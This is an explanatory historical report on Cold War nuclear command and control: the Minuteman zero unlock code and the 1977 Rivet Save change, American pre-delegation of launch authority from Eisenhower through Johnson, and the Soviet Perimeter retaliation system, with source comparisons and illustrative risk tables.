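In the 1990s that last possibility began to look more realistic. Bruce Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, describes a highly classified Pentagon investigation that found an electronic weakness in the radio network for sending launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. Hackers could have taken remote control of the main transmitter. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. According to Blair, the Air Force's missile crews got no such instruction, because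 their missiles might be destroyed if they delayed during a surprise attack. A submarine could wait and check, since an enemy was unlikely to find it in the meantime.

By 1997 the Navy was also planning to add use controls to its submarines, and it later did. The system was apparently closer to a coded switch on the launch equipment than to a PAL inside each warhead.

### The Minuteman zeros

The Minuteman is an American intercontinental missile kept in an underground silo. Two-person crews control groups of these missiles from separate underground launch centres. Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover Minuteman missiles. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August of that year the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for them until it had considered a feasibility report.

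McNamara later believed he had settled the matter. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?* quotes an account by Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer in the early to mid-1970s before he became a researcher and a campaigner against nuclear weapons. Blair recalls asking McNamara about the locks. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and regarded them as essential. Blair told him that the locks were there but that everyone knew the combination, because the Strategic Air Command had quietly set them all to zero. McNamara was outraged and asked, "Who the hell authorized that?"

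After the story reappeared in the press in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Air Force answered that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported.

Blair (2015) replied with documents. The launch centre had a panel with eight wheels for entering a code, and a switch that sent the enabling command to the missiles. The crew's launch keys had no effect until the missiles received that command. According to the technical manual in force in June 1973, the wheels stood at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The wartime checklist included turning the switch but had no step for entering a code, which suggests that the zeros were not just a peacetime setting. The March 1978 manual added a step for inserting an unlock code first.

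Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes a two-part programme called Rivet Save. The command first had to remove the enabling code from the launch centre, ending the centre's "independent launch capability". It then installed a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received a code from outside, as part of the launch order.

This history is better evidence than the argument about zeros, because the Air Force could not have removed the code from the launch centres in 1977 unless it was already there. The denial may still be true in a narrow sense, because the missile itself may never have received eight zeros. That is a guess based on the older manual, which describes the switch as making a "secure code" available to the next panel. Either way, a crew before 1977 needed no code from anyone else.

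Other parts of the story are less certain. Press reports dated the zeros from 1962, but Blair's manual shows the setting only for 1973, and the undecided question of August 1963 makes the earliest date doubtful. In his reply, Blair cites no order in which the Strategic Air Command chose the zeros or explained why. He says the command worried far less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might interfere with a wartime order. This is plausible, but it is one former officer's account of other people's motives. Bellovin, who knew how much the Pentagon feared malfunctions, was not particularly surprised by the zeros.

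Bellovin's main complaint was that this code was not a PAL, and Blair agreed in his 2014 essay that the switch unlocked the missile, not the warhead. The claim that the codes to America's nuclear warheads were all zeros is therefore wrong. However, the distinction would have made little difference in an unauthorized launch. By Blair's description, the flight sensors were then the only safeguard against a launched warhead detonating, and an unauthorized launch would satisfy them.

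### Why the code changed in 1977

The recorded reason for the change was a plan to cut staff, and had little to do with any new fear of rogue officers. The Strategic Air Command had wanted for years to save money by employing fewer missile crews. Each crew would then have to go on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift.

This conflicted with the two-person rule, under which two qualified people had to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. If one was asleep, the other was effectively alone with equipment that could launch missiles. The command's history says the modifications were meant to prevent an unauthorized launch while one crew member slept. After the change, the code had to come from outside, so the officer who stayed awake could not enable the missiles, whatever he did to the panel or his colleague.

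Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the rule, and that the Air Force had ignored it. If so, the safeguard meant to make up for the open code was partly missing. The command fixed the problem only when it wanted to officially allow crews to nap.

Bellovin suggests another influence. In 1977 Blair published an article showing that somebody might capture a missile silo, and officials apparently reacted quickly. Both accounts could be true. The command's own history, though, presents the new lock as a condition for cutting the number of crews, which would explain why an organization that had lived with an open code for years suddenly paid to replace its panels. Because the code now came from outside, a crew that was cut off could no longer launch. Officers had always complained about this danger, but the Strategic Air Command accepted it in return for a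 smaller payroll.

### Installing a lock and using it

The organization that a coded lock is supposed to restrain often keeps the codes and writes the procedures. If McNamara had sent inspectors to every launch centre, they would have found the panels in place. But to learn whether the panels restrained anyone, they would have had to read the crew's checklist or ask a lieutenant what he would do if the order came.

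Wiesner had openly accepted that headquarters in Europe might give the custodians the numbers for the locks in an emergency. Somebody in authority would have to decide to do so, and could in principle take back control by changing the numbers. According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command made that decision itself for Minuteman, the decision applied in peacetime as well as war, and the Secretary of Defense didn't know.

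The bombers were an intermediate case. Blair writes that bombs in storage at an air base had working PALs, so a thief would have found them locked. When crews loaded the bombs onto aircraft on alert, they set the PALs to zero and relied on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. The aircrew still needed a code to drop a bomb, but anyone who took a bomb off the aircraft would have found the weapon unlocked.

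The outside code has remained part of the Minuteman system. Jason Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about the current missiles, that two separate crews must also turn their keys to send two "launch votes". An officer tells him that one crew cannot launch alone. Blair describes a wartime exception. If the other four crews in a squadron are dead, or if none of them vetoes the launch, a single crew's vote will launch all fifty missiles after at least thirty minutes. The Air Force thus kept a way for one surviving crew to carry out an order, but since 1977 that crew has also needed a code it does not hold.

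## When could American commanders fire without the President?

For much of the Cold War, the codes and launch orders that crews waited for did not have to come from the President. Between 1956 and 1960 Eisenhower approved secret instructions that let senior officers use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. Kennedy and Johnson left those instructions in force. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him that the orders then in effect were dangerous, because a small or accidental attack could set off a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China.

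### Air defence came first

Eisenhower first gave advance approval for the nuclear weapons meant to shoot down bombers. In April 1956 he allowed commanders to fire them, under set conditions, at aircraft attacking the United States, its territories or the identification zones off its coasts. A bomber might be in range for only a few minutes, so a crew that had to reach the President first could easily lose the chance to fire.

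Feaver and Geers think the case for pre-delegation is much stronger for air-defence weapons than for long-range ones. They point out that there is little time to fire air-defence weapons, and that the warheads would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, creating far less pressure to escalate than a warhead on enemy territory would. Eisenhower seems to have reasoned similarly. According to the National Security Archive, he considered advance authority to hit specific military targets, well away from civilian populations, "a very much less serious matter".

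This authority still covered many weapons. Burr cites the historian Christopher Bright, who found that air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961.

### What Eisenhower added in 1957

Officials were soon drafting a much broader authorization. Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, describes a February 1957 version that would have covered hostile attacks nearly anywhere, except minor attacks and attacks on minor forces. It would have limited commanders to the number and size of weapons that the military targets required, and they would have had to report to the President immediately.

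Eisenhower approved the final authorisation on 22 May 1957. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written later by James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, it also let commanders use nuclear weapons against an attack from the sea, in defence of American forces abroad, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. None of this could take effect until the Department of Defense had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them, and Eisenhower had approved them. Eisenhower kept revising the main document, so it carries dates from January 1959 to May 1960.

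The officers who held the authority were called "Authorizing Commanders" and included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven three- or four-star generals and admirals held it between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation if a nuclear attack on the United States cut off the President and his successors, as the National Security Archive (2001) noted when it published the instructions.

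| Attack | What a commander could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| From the air, on the United States | Use nuclear weapons against the aircraft | Only over American territory and the coastal zones |
| From the sea, on the United States | Use them against the attackers | Only in American territory and nearby international waters |
| On major American forces abroad or at sea | Use them against the attacking forces | Agreements with the host country; no automatic attack on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |
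| Nuclear attack on the United States itself | Retaliate against the country responsible | Only if the President and his successors were out of reach |

The limit on attacking Soviet territory comes from a summary that McGeorge Bundy wrote for Johnson in September 1964. Bundy also wrote that, after an attack by Soviet strategic forces, a senior commander had to "make every effort" to consult the President, as far as he could while preserving his command.

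### A conventional attack could be enough

An attack on American forces abroad did not have to be nuclear for a commander to respond with nuclear weapons. The draft that Lay examined defined an attack as a major hostile assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country's security or to major American forces. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) gives the example of a sudden invasion of West Germany that overwhelms American troops with tanks and ordinary artillery. In that case, the head of the European Command could have used nuclear weapons first if he could not reach the President in time.

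Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it fitted how he expected to defend Europe. American and NATO plans in the 1950s called for early use of nuclear weapons in any major war there. He also believed that Soviet leaders would not make a decision that would destroy their own country, and Burr thinks this belief helped him tolerate the risks.

The orders to the European Command, which the State Department published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, also make the defence of American forces on foreign soil subject to any agreement with the host country. A commander might therefore have the President's permission to fire but not the host government's.

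### When the authority began and ended

A commander could fire nuclear weapons only when there was no time, or no way, to get a decision from the President or someone acting for him. This authority lapsed as soon as the commander could communicate with either of them again. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs told the head of the Strategic Air Command to make sure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

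It is harder to tell how a commander was supposed to know that war had begun. Under the orders in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the head of the Atlantic Command had to prepare every possible means of communication in advance and use them to find out whether an attack had really happened. He could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communications were impossible. This kept him from acting on the first missed call, but it also meant that silence counted as evidence of war. Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had hit the continental United States. Censors have removed so much of the surrounding text that it is unclear what the Atlantic commander needed besides silence.

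Bombers, at least, could be called back after takeoff. The Atlantic commander had to warn his retaliatory aircrews that they might get an order to turn back before they reached their targets.

### How Eisenhower tightened the wording

Eisenhower spent a surprising amount of time on the text. In June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but admitted at the same meeting that the need for speed might require more delegation. In December he returned to how far down the authority could go. He did not want a top commander to pass it to subordinates such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe without the President's specific approval.

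John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, was more worried about allies. He expected the instructions to leak, and thought allied governments might then restrict American nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

Lay found other problems when he checked the August 1958 draft. It cited a submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port as an example of an attack, which hardly fit the draft's own definition of a major assault. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead. He also noticed that a commander defending his forces could strike attacking units inside Soviet territory,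 which with long-range weapons might amount to retaliation. Bundy's later summary suggests the rules on this became stricter.

In November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, that he wanted to avoid "giving license" to use nuclear weapons. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance himself, and he wanted Gates to meet the commanders so that they would all be "of one mind" about the letter and spirit of the orders.

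Careful wording can prevent a misunderstanding, but it does little to stop a commander who understands his orders and disagrees with them. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Nothing in Eisenhower's instructions allowed this. Eisenhower trusted his top commanders not to exceed their authority. The political scientist Peter Roman has asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up some of their control over something so critical, and Burr still considered that a challenging question when the instructions came out in 2001.

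### Kennedy and Johnson keep the arrangement

On 19 January 1961, the day before the inauguration, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed Kennedy the book of advance authorisations. The authorisations were meant to ensure that the country "could not be caught by surprise", according to the record of the briefing quoted in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020). Less than two weeks later, Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the President might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

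Kennedy ordered locks on the nuclear weapons in Europe but left the instructions unchanged, so they applied during the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis. According to Feaver and Geers, NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, had prior authority during both crises to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Burr (2025) describes how Kennedy also asked, in early 1962, what he should say to the Pentagon's war room to launch an immediate strike, and how the people there would know it was him.

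McNamara also had doubts about pre-delegation, and in January 1963 he called it "not in the US interest", according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the President should decide how to respond. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions. Johnson did so on the understanding that they were basically the same as Eisenhower's.

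That autumn Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, spoke publicly about pre-delegation. Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

### Furtherance and the change of October 1968

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. On 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings mostly about Vietnam, Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford asked Johnson to revise them. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) give his three recommendations:

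1. If someone attacked the United States and commanders could not find the President, the old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Commanders should now be able to respond against either country alone, and to make the response a limited one.
2. The response to a conventional attack should be conventional, where the existing plan called for a nuclear one.
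3. There should be two documents instead of one. (The second was a reference list of agreements with foreign governments.)

Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed with the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

If a Soviet missile launched by accident had killed the President in Washington, commanders following the old orders would have responded with an all-out attack on both the Soviet Union and China, even though China had no part in the launch. The new orders would have let them make a smaller attack on the Soviet Union alone, but they would still have had to work out, without the President, that the launch was an accident.

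Strangely, the old orders included both the Soviet Union and China, although the 1959 instructions had allowed retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible". The most likely explanation is that commanders needed a war plan to carry out, and the first national plan for nuclear war, drawn up in 1960, was a single massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, recounts that General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, called it "unfair" to include China if it had not provoked the attack. A later version of the plan let the President spare particular countries, but the 1964 Furtherance instructions apparently did not tell commanders to do so in his absence.

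The second change is harder to interpret. Burr takes the notes to mean that even a conventional attack could have brought the full nuclear response, but Bundy had written in 1964 that commanders abroad could not automatically strike Soviet territory. Both would be right if the "nuclear" answer meant using battlefield weapons against the invading army. The notes are too short to settle this or to show what a "limited response" would have involved. Burr sees the change as a step towards a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, but Johnson could still have ordered first use himself, and the Pentagon reminded commanders that their 1956 air-defence authority remained in effect.

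Historians had to wait decades for any of this. The version of the State Department's *Notes of Meeting* (1968) in the department's official history included Rostow's remark that something had been dangerous but left out all three recommendations. A federal appeals panel released the full notes in 2012.

### Did it end in 1976?

Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's incoming national security adviser. Nobody outside the government knows whether Nixon changed them. Feaver and Geers write that in 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the pre-delegation arrangements from the 1950s. But the National Security Archive cites studies by Bruce Blair indicating that pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. Both accounts could be true, since the planned revocation might have been partial, or a later administration might have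 restored some of the authority.

What has happened since then is not public. Presidents Carter and Reagan developed elaborate plans to keep a successor alive and able to command, and these may have replaced pre-delegation. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a December 2017 email in which Strategic Command bases nuclear authority on the laws about who may exercise the powers of the presidency. That fits a reliance on successors, but it doesn't prove that no commander has pre-delegated authority.

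### The case for letting commanders act

A government needs a backup if an enemy could prevent the use of its whole arsenal by killing one person or cutting a few communication links. Feaver and Geers compare pre-delegation with two alternatives. The first is the legal line of succession, which runs from the Vice President through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. One attack on Washington could kill most of these people, and few of the survivors would know enough about the war plans to direct a nuclear war. Officials got the order of succession wrong even in the calm of March 1964, when there was no Vice President. Johnson and his advisers assumed that power would pass to McNamara, although the Speaker of the House was legally next, and Johnson's military aide recorded the wrong order in his notes of a meeting with the Joint Chiefs.

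The second alternative is for military command to pass automatically from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then down through the senior officers. Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would accept this or that the Supreme Court would allow it. Automatic succession could also produce several "presidents" at once if some of these people lost and then regained contact.

Pre-delegation has a better legal basis. *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a survey of the rules in several countries, says that an American president may delegate his authority to subordinate officers. He can set the conditions as narrowly as he likes, and he takes control back when communications return. Pre-delegation also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network built to survive a nuclear war.

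### Why a commander must be able to fake an order

Feaver and Geers base their central objection on the purpose of pre-delegation, which is to let a commander act when he has lost all contact with Washington. He therefore can't depend on anything Washington would have to send him. He needs access to the codes if the weapons have locks, and the means to authenticate a message if crews obey only authenticated ones.

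But these tools also work when the President can be reached. The crew that receives the order can't tell whether the commander has really lost contact, because the message looks the same. Requiring two officers to act together doesn't help much, since both would see a valid order. Anyone who can give a legitimate order alone can therefore also give an illegitimate one that looks legitimate to everybody below him. The only remaining safeguards are the commander's integrity and perhaps the suspicions of the staff around him.

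Delegating this authority also creates practical problems. The President has to write rules for situations he can barely imagine. Rules that are too rigid may not fit the real crisis, but loosening them too much leaves the commander making policy. The President may also take the authority back too late, because a commander who regains contact halfway through an attack may already have launched missiles.

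### How many commanders should have the authority?

If each of *k* commanders has a 30 per cent chance of surviving an attack and being able to give orders, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7^*k*, so the chance that at least one can retaliate is 1 − 0.7^*k*. If each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the authority in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse that year is 1 − 0.9999^*k*, or about *k* in 10,000 when *k* is small. These figures are invented for illustration.

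| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one can retaliate | Chance of a misuse in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 7 | 92% | About 7 in 10,000 |
| 14 | 99% | About 14 in 10,000 |

Going from one commander to seven adds about 62 percentage points to the chance of retaliation. Going from seven to fourteen adds fewer than 8 points but roughly doubles the risk of misuse. That risk is present every year, while the extra commanders are needed only if an attack comes.

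The calculation assumes that the commanders survive or fail independently of one another, which is probably wrong, because an enemy planning a decapitation strike would aim at all of them together, and they might rely on the same transmitters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack destroys something they all need, and keep each commander's overall chance at 30 per cent. Seven commanders then give a 77 per cent chance of retaliation instead of 92, and fourteen give 80 per cent instead of 99. Adding more commanders can't raise the figure above 80 per cent.

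Misuse by one commander isn't independent of misuse by another, because a single false report that Washington had been destroyed could mislead several of them on the same day. If each commander's risk stays the same, this overlap makes a year with any misuse somewhat less likely, but when misuse does happen, more than one commander might fire.

The fourteenth commander might also be less reliable than the first. A president would presumably start with the officers he trusted most, and Eisenhower's reluctance to go below the top commands suggests that he thought this way. Under the 1968 orders, however, some commanders' "personal authority" would pass to someone else if they were unavailable, so more people might end up with it than were on the list.

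### Did pre-delegation make a first strike less likely?

A supporter could reply that the table leaves out the main benefit. If Soviet leaders knew that killing the President would not prevent retaliation, they would have less reason to try, and the commanders would never need to use their authority.

To be worthwhile, pre-delegation would have to reduce the risk of a Soviet first strike by more than it added to the risk of misuse, which was 7 in 10,000 a year in the example. This assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of a first strike were 1 in 100 a year, pre-delegation would have to reduce it by about 7 per cent, which seems possible. If the chance were only 1 in 10,000 a year, even eliminating it would not be enough. The argument is therefore strongest if a surprise attack was a real possibility, as many American officials believed in the 1950s.

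Deterrence also requires the enemy to know about the arrangement, or at least suspect it, and successive presidents kept it extremely secret. Even the people who wrote top-secret American studies of the command system's weaknesses could not discuss it. Johnson's denial in 1964 would have weakened any deterrent effect if Soviet leaders believed him, but they may not have. LeMay's successor, General Thomas Power, had told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons, and a cautious Soviet planner could have guessed that some such arrangement existed. American documents can't show how much weight Moscow gave to that guess.

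Pre-delegation might also have reduced the danger even if the enemy did not know about it. The National Security Archive argues that presidents issued the instructions partly to prevent a catastrophic nuclear exchange, by limiting what commanders could do alone. As early as 1950 LeMay was arguing that senior officers must be able to act if Washington was destroyed, and he later believed that he had in effect gained this authority. Written limits were probably safer than leaving such men to decide for themselves, but not safer than a clear order never to fire without the President. The limits also depended on Soviet leaders seeing nuclear strikes on their invading army as something less than all-out war, and those leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

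A president who knows that others can retaliate after his death also has less reason to fire at the first warning. This is an advantage, but it moves the hasty decision to a commander who may know less than the President would have, which worried McNamara. The danger depends greatly on the commander's orders. Pre-delegation may have helped deter a Soviet first strike, but it can't have needed standing orders to destroy China as well.

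## What did the Soviet Perimeter system automate, and what did it leave to people?

Soviet leaders feared that nobody might be left to order retaliation, the same worry that led Eisenhower to authorize his generals in advance. They built Perimeter, a system of sensors, a buried command post and rockets that broadcast launch orders. The system was mostly automatic, but on the best evidence a few duty officers still had to decide whether to fire. People who worked on Soviet nuclear forces have given conflicting accounts of this. Many writers also call the system "Dead Hand", but some specialists keep that name for a fully automatic version that they think nobody built.

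### The fear of losing Moscow

In 1972 the Soviet leadership took part in an exercise in which an imagined American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was present recalled that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when he was asked to push a button, and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) draws this account from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former Soviet officers and officials. Nearly all the interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. American war plans did include an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming.

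By the early 1980s Soviet leaders also feared that American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could destroy Moscow within six minutes, leaving them almost no time to respond. This account comes from Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that draws on the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. The leaders were also old and often ill. Konstantin Chernenko spent much of his time in power in a hospital bed.

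A leader in this position could fire on warning and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk dying before giving the order. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Soviet planners considered firing on warning alone in the late 1960s but chose instead to ride out an attack and respond afterwards. Their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough to leave time for a decision, and the planners expected many of their silos to survive. From the early 1980s they prepared to respond while an attack was still going on, but only after the first warheads had exploded. Beudot says that Soviet policy before Perimeter was to fire on warning, but Podvig is the better source because he has studied Soviet forces for decades and interviewed people who planned them.

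This plan depended on an order getting through after Moscow had been hit. In peacetime, Podvig explains, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch. They could therefore send it on a warning that might be false, and then wait for proof. But if they died while waiting, nobody would be there to send the launch order through the open channels.

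### Sensors, a bunker and rockets that carried orders

Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. They sent their readings to a crew in a spherical concrete bunker deep underground. The crew could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order as they flew over the missile fields.

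Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, gave the first detailed public description of Perimeter in a 1993 newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He wrote that a radio station near Moscow would send the order through a buried antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would record the order, launch themselves and transmit it for about half an hour. Modern Soviet missiles that received it would then fire without help from their crews, even if the crews were dead.

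Bypassing the missile crews also removed people who might hesitate. Beudot, citing Hoffman, reports that in exercises many Soviet officers tried to call headquarters back to ask whether a launch order was real. Calling back is useful if the order is a mistake, but it could stop retaliation if headquarters no longer exists.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the whole chain. According to Blair, the General Staff, the top military command, sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to SS-18 intercontinental missiles in Kazakhstan, one of which launched and flew to the test range in Kamchatka. Smith (2009) notes in *The Dead Hand* that Western satellites saw both launches, about forty minutes apart,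 but nobody thought them exceptional.

The test is good evidence that a rocket could launch a missile by sending it an order. It is much weaker evidence of who would have decided to send the order in a war, since the General Staff started the exercise and the sensors had no real nuclear explosions to detect.

### The sequence Yarynich described

The fullest inside account comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who worked on Perimeter. In an obituary in West Hawaii Today, Hoffman writes that in 1984 Yarynich took on the job of perfecting what was then a troubled system, and that it went on combat duty the next year. Yarynich later described its working to the American journalist Nicholas Thompson. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises the steps:

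1. Senior officials switch the system on in a crisis. Until they do, it can't launch anything.
2. The system looks for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil.
3. If it finds them, it checks whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work. If they do, and if somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system assumes that someone is alive to give orders, and shuts down.
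4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes at once to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

Blair's 1993 account matches most of this. In it, too, the General Staff activates the system beforehand, using a "fail deadly" message that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. This message, Yarynich's switch and Podvig's preliminary command may well be the same act. Blair also says that the sensors detect explosions and a break in communications. But in his version the equipment itself then forms and transmits the launch order, with a small team there only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", whereas Yarynich says the crew decides whether to launch.

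The two accounts are not independent. Hoffman says Yarynich was one of the people who told Blair about Perimeter in the early 1990s. Blair also spoke to other Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials corroborated key details, but it isn't clear that these officials knew what the crew was for. When Blair's article appeared, The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Blair later used the word "semi-automatic", which is close to Hoffman's "partially automatic".

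Podvig thinks Blair confused two questions. Whether a missile can leave its silo without its crew has little to do with whether a machine or a person decides to start the launch sequence. In the comments under the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig flatly denied that Perimeter had ever had an automatic response. By 2025 he was more careful, and wrote that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew would have had.

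### Did anyone build a fully automatic version?

Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system. An account on Daily Kos (2009), which seems to retell Hoffman's, says they drew up plans for a system without the men in the bunker but decided it was too risky to leave the decision to machines. General Andrian Danilevich, who oversaw the General Staff's main work on nuclear strategy, told the Pentagon's contractor that the Soviets had explored systems in which the sensors themselves would launch the command rockets, found them "too dangerous and unreliable", and stopped developing them.

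However, Burr and Savranskaya report that several others in the same set of interviews said the automatic trigger had been deployed, to be activated only in a crisis. Besides Danilevich, the study cites Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, and Viktor Surikov, who had spent over thirty years building and testing missiles. The disagreement might be partly about words. Yarynich also described a system with automatic sensors that someone switches on in a crisis, and an officer could call that an automatic trigger even if a crew stood between the sensors and the rockets. But this is a guess, and some of the interviewees may have meant the term literally.

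The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automatic is an internal paper from 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department for military industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. He complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis after which they would notify the enemy. Belyakov wanted this system and was writing to colleagues, so he had no reason to pretend that it didn't exist. Perimeter went on duty the same year, so Belyakov, who was in a position to know, did not regard it as fully automatic. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea never won enough support among the leaders, and that the command system never operated that way.

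| Claim | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Command rockets could launch missiles without their crews | The 1984 test, which American intelligence tracked; Blair's and Podvig's accounts | Strong |
| Perimeter went on duty in 1985 | Yarynich, through West Hawaii Today | Good, but mostly from one insider |
| Officers in the bunker had to decide | Yarynich, through several journalists | Fair; Podvig considers their freedom of action unknown |
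| Leaders considered full automation and did not adopt it | Belyakov's paper of 1985; Danilevich's interview | Good for the period up to 1985, weaker afterwards |
| An automatic trigger existed for use in crises | Interviews that Burr and Savranskaya summarise | Weak to fair; other insiders contradict it |

Many of the articles that describe Perimeter trace back to Yarynich, so their number makes the account look more certain than it is. He knew the system firsthand and took personal risks to talk about it, but he had also helped build it and was proud of parts of it.

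### What each extra condition costs

Requiring several conditions before a launch works like placing two safety devices in series in a warhead. Each added condition makes a false launch less likely, because every condition would have to be wrongly met, but it also adds a way for real retaliation to fail.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that on any day when the system is switched on, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors falsely report a nuclear explosion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the links to the General Staff seem dead although the leaders are alive. If both happen, the crew is fooled half the time. In a real decapitation strike, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone has already switched the system on. If so, the sensors detect the attack 95 per cent of the time, the system correctly finds the links dead 95 per cent of the time, and the crew fires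 90 per cent of the time.

| What must happen before a launch | Chance of a false launch on a day when the system is on | Chance of retaliation after a real decapitation strike |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors report explosions | 1 in 1,000 | 76% |
| The same, and the links are dead | 1 in 1 million | 72% |
| The same, and the crew agrees | 1 in 2 million | 65% |

The check on communications seems worthwhile here, since it makes a false launch a thousand times less likely and lowers the chance of retaliation by only 4 percentage points. The crew halves the remaining risk and lowers the chance of retaliation by 7 points. It is worth having only because it refuses more often when the attack isn't real. If the officers also refused half the time in a real attack, they would do no better than a coin toss, and the chance of retaliation would drop to 36 per cent.

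The figures in the middle column also assume that the conditions fail independently, which is very unlikely in war. Suppose heavy conventional bombing causes the sensors' false report. The same bombs might have cut the cables to the General Staff, so the chance that the links seem dead could be 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 1,000. A crew that already knew the country was at war might be fooled nine times out of ten. The chance of a false launch that day would then be 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 9/10, or about 1 in 2,200, which is about 900 times the figure in the table. Leaders would have switched the system on in this kind of period.

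Podvig mentions that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target might be reasonable for peacetime, when the system is off, but it would be much harder to justify for a country under bombardment.

A single nuclear explosion in the wrong place might satisfy all the technical conditions. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for one explosion, presuming it was an accident. But if an American missile launched by accident had hit Moscow and killed them, the sensors would have correctly detected a nuclear explosion and the communication links would have been dead. The bunker crew would have had to work out for itself that this wasn't a war. In 1968, Johnson's advisers worried about the same accident in reverse.

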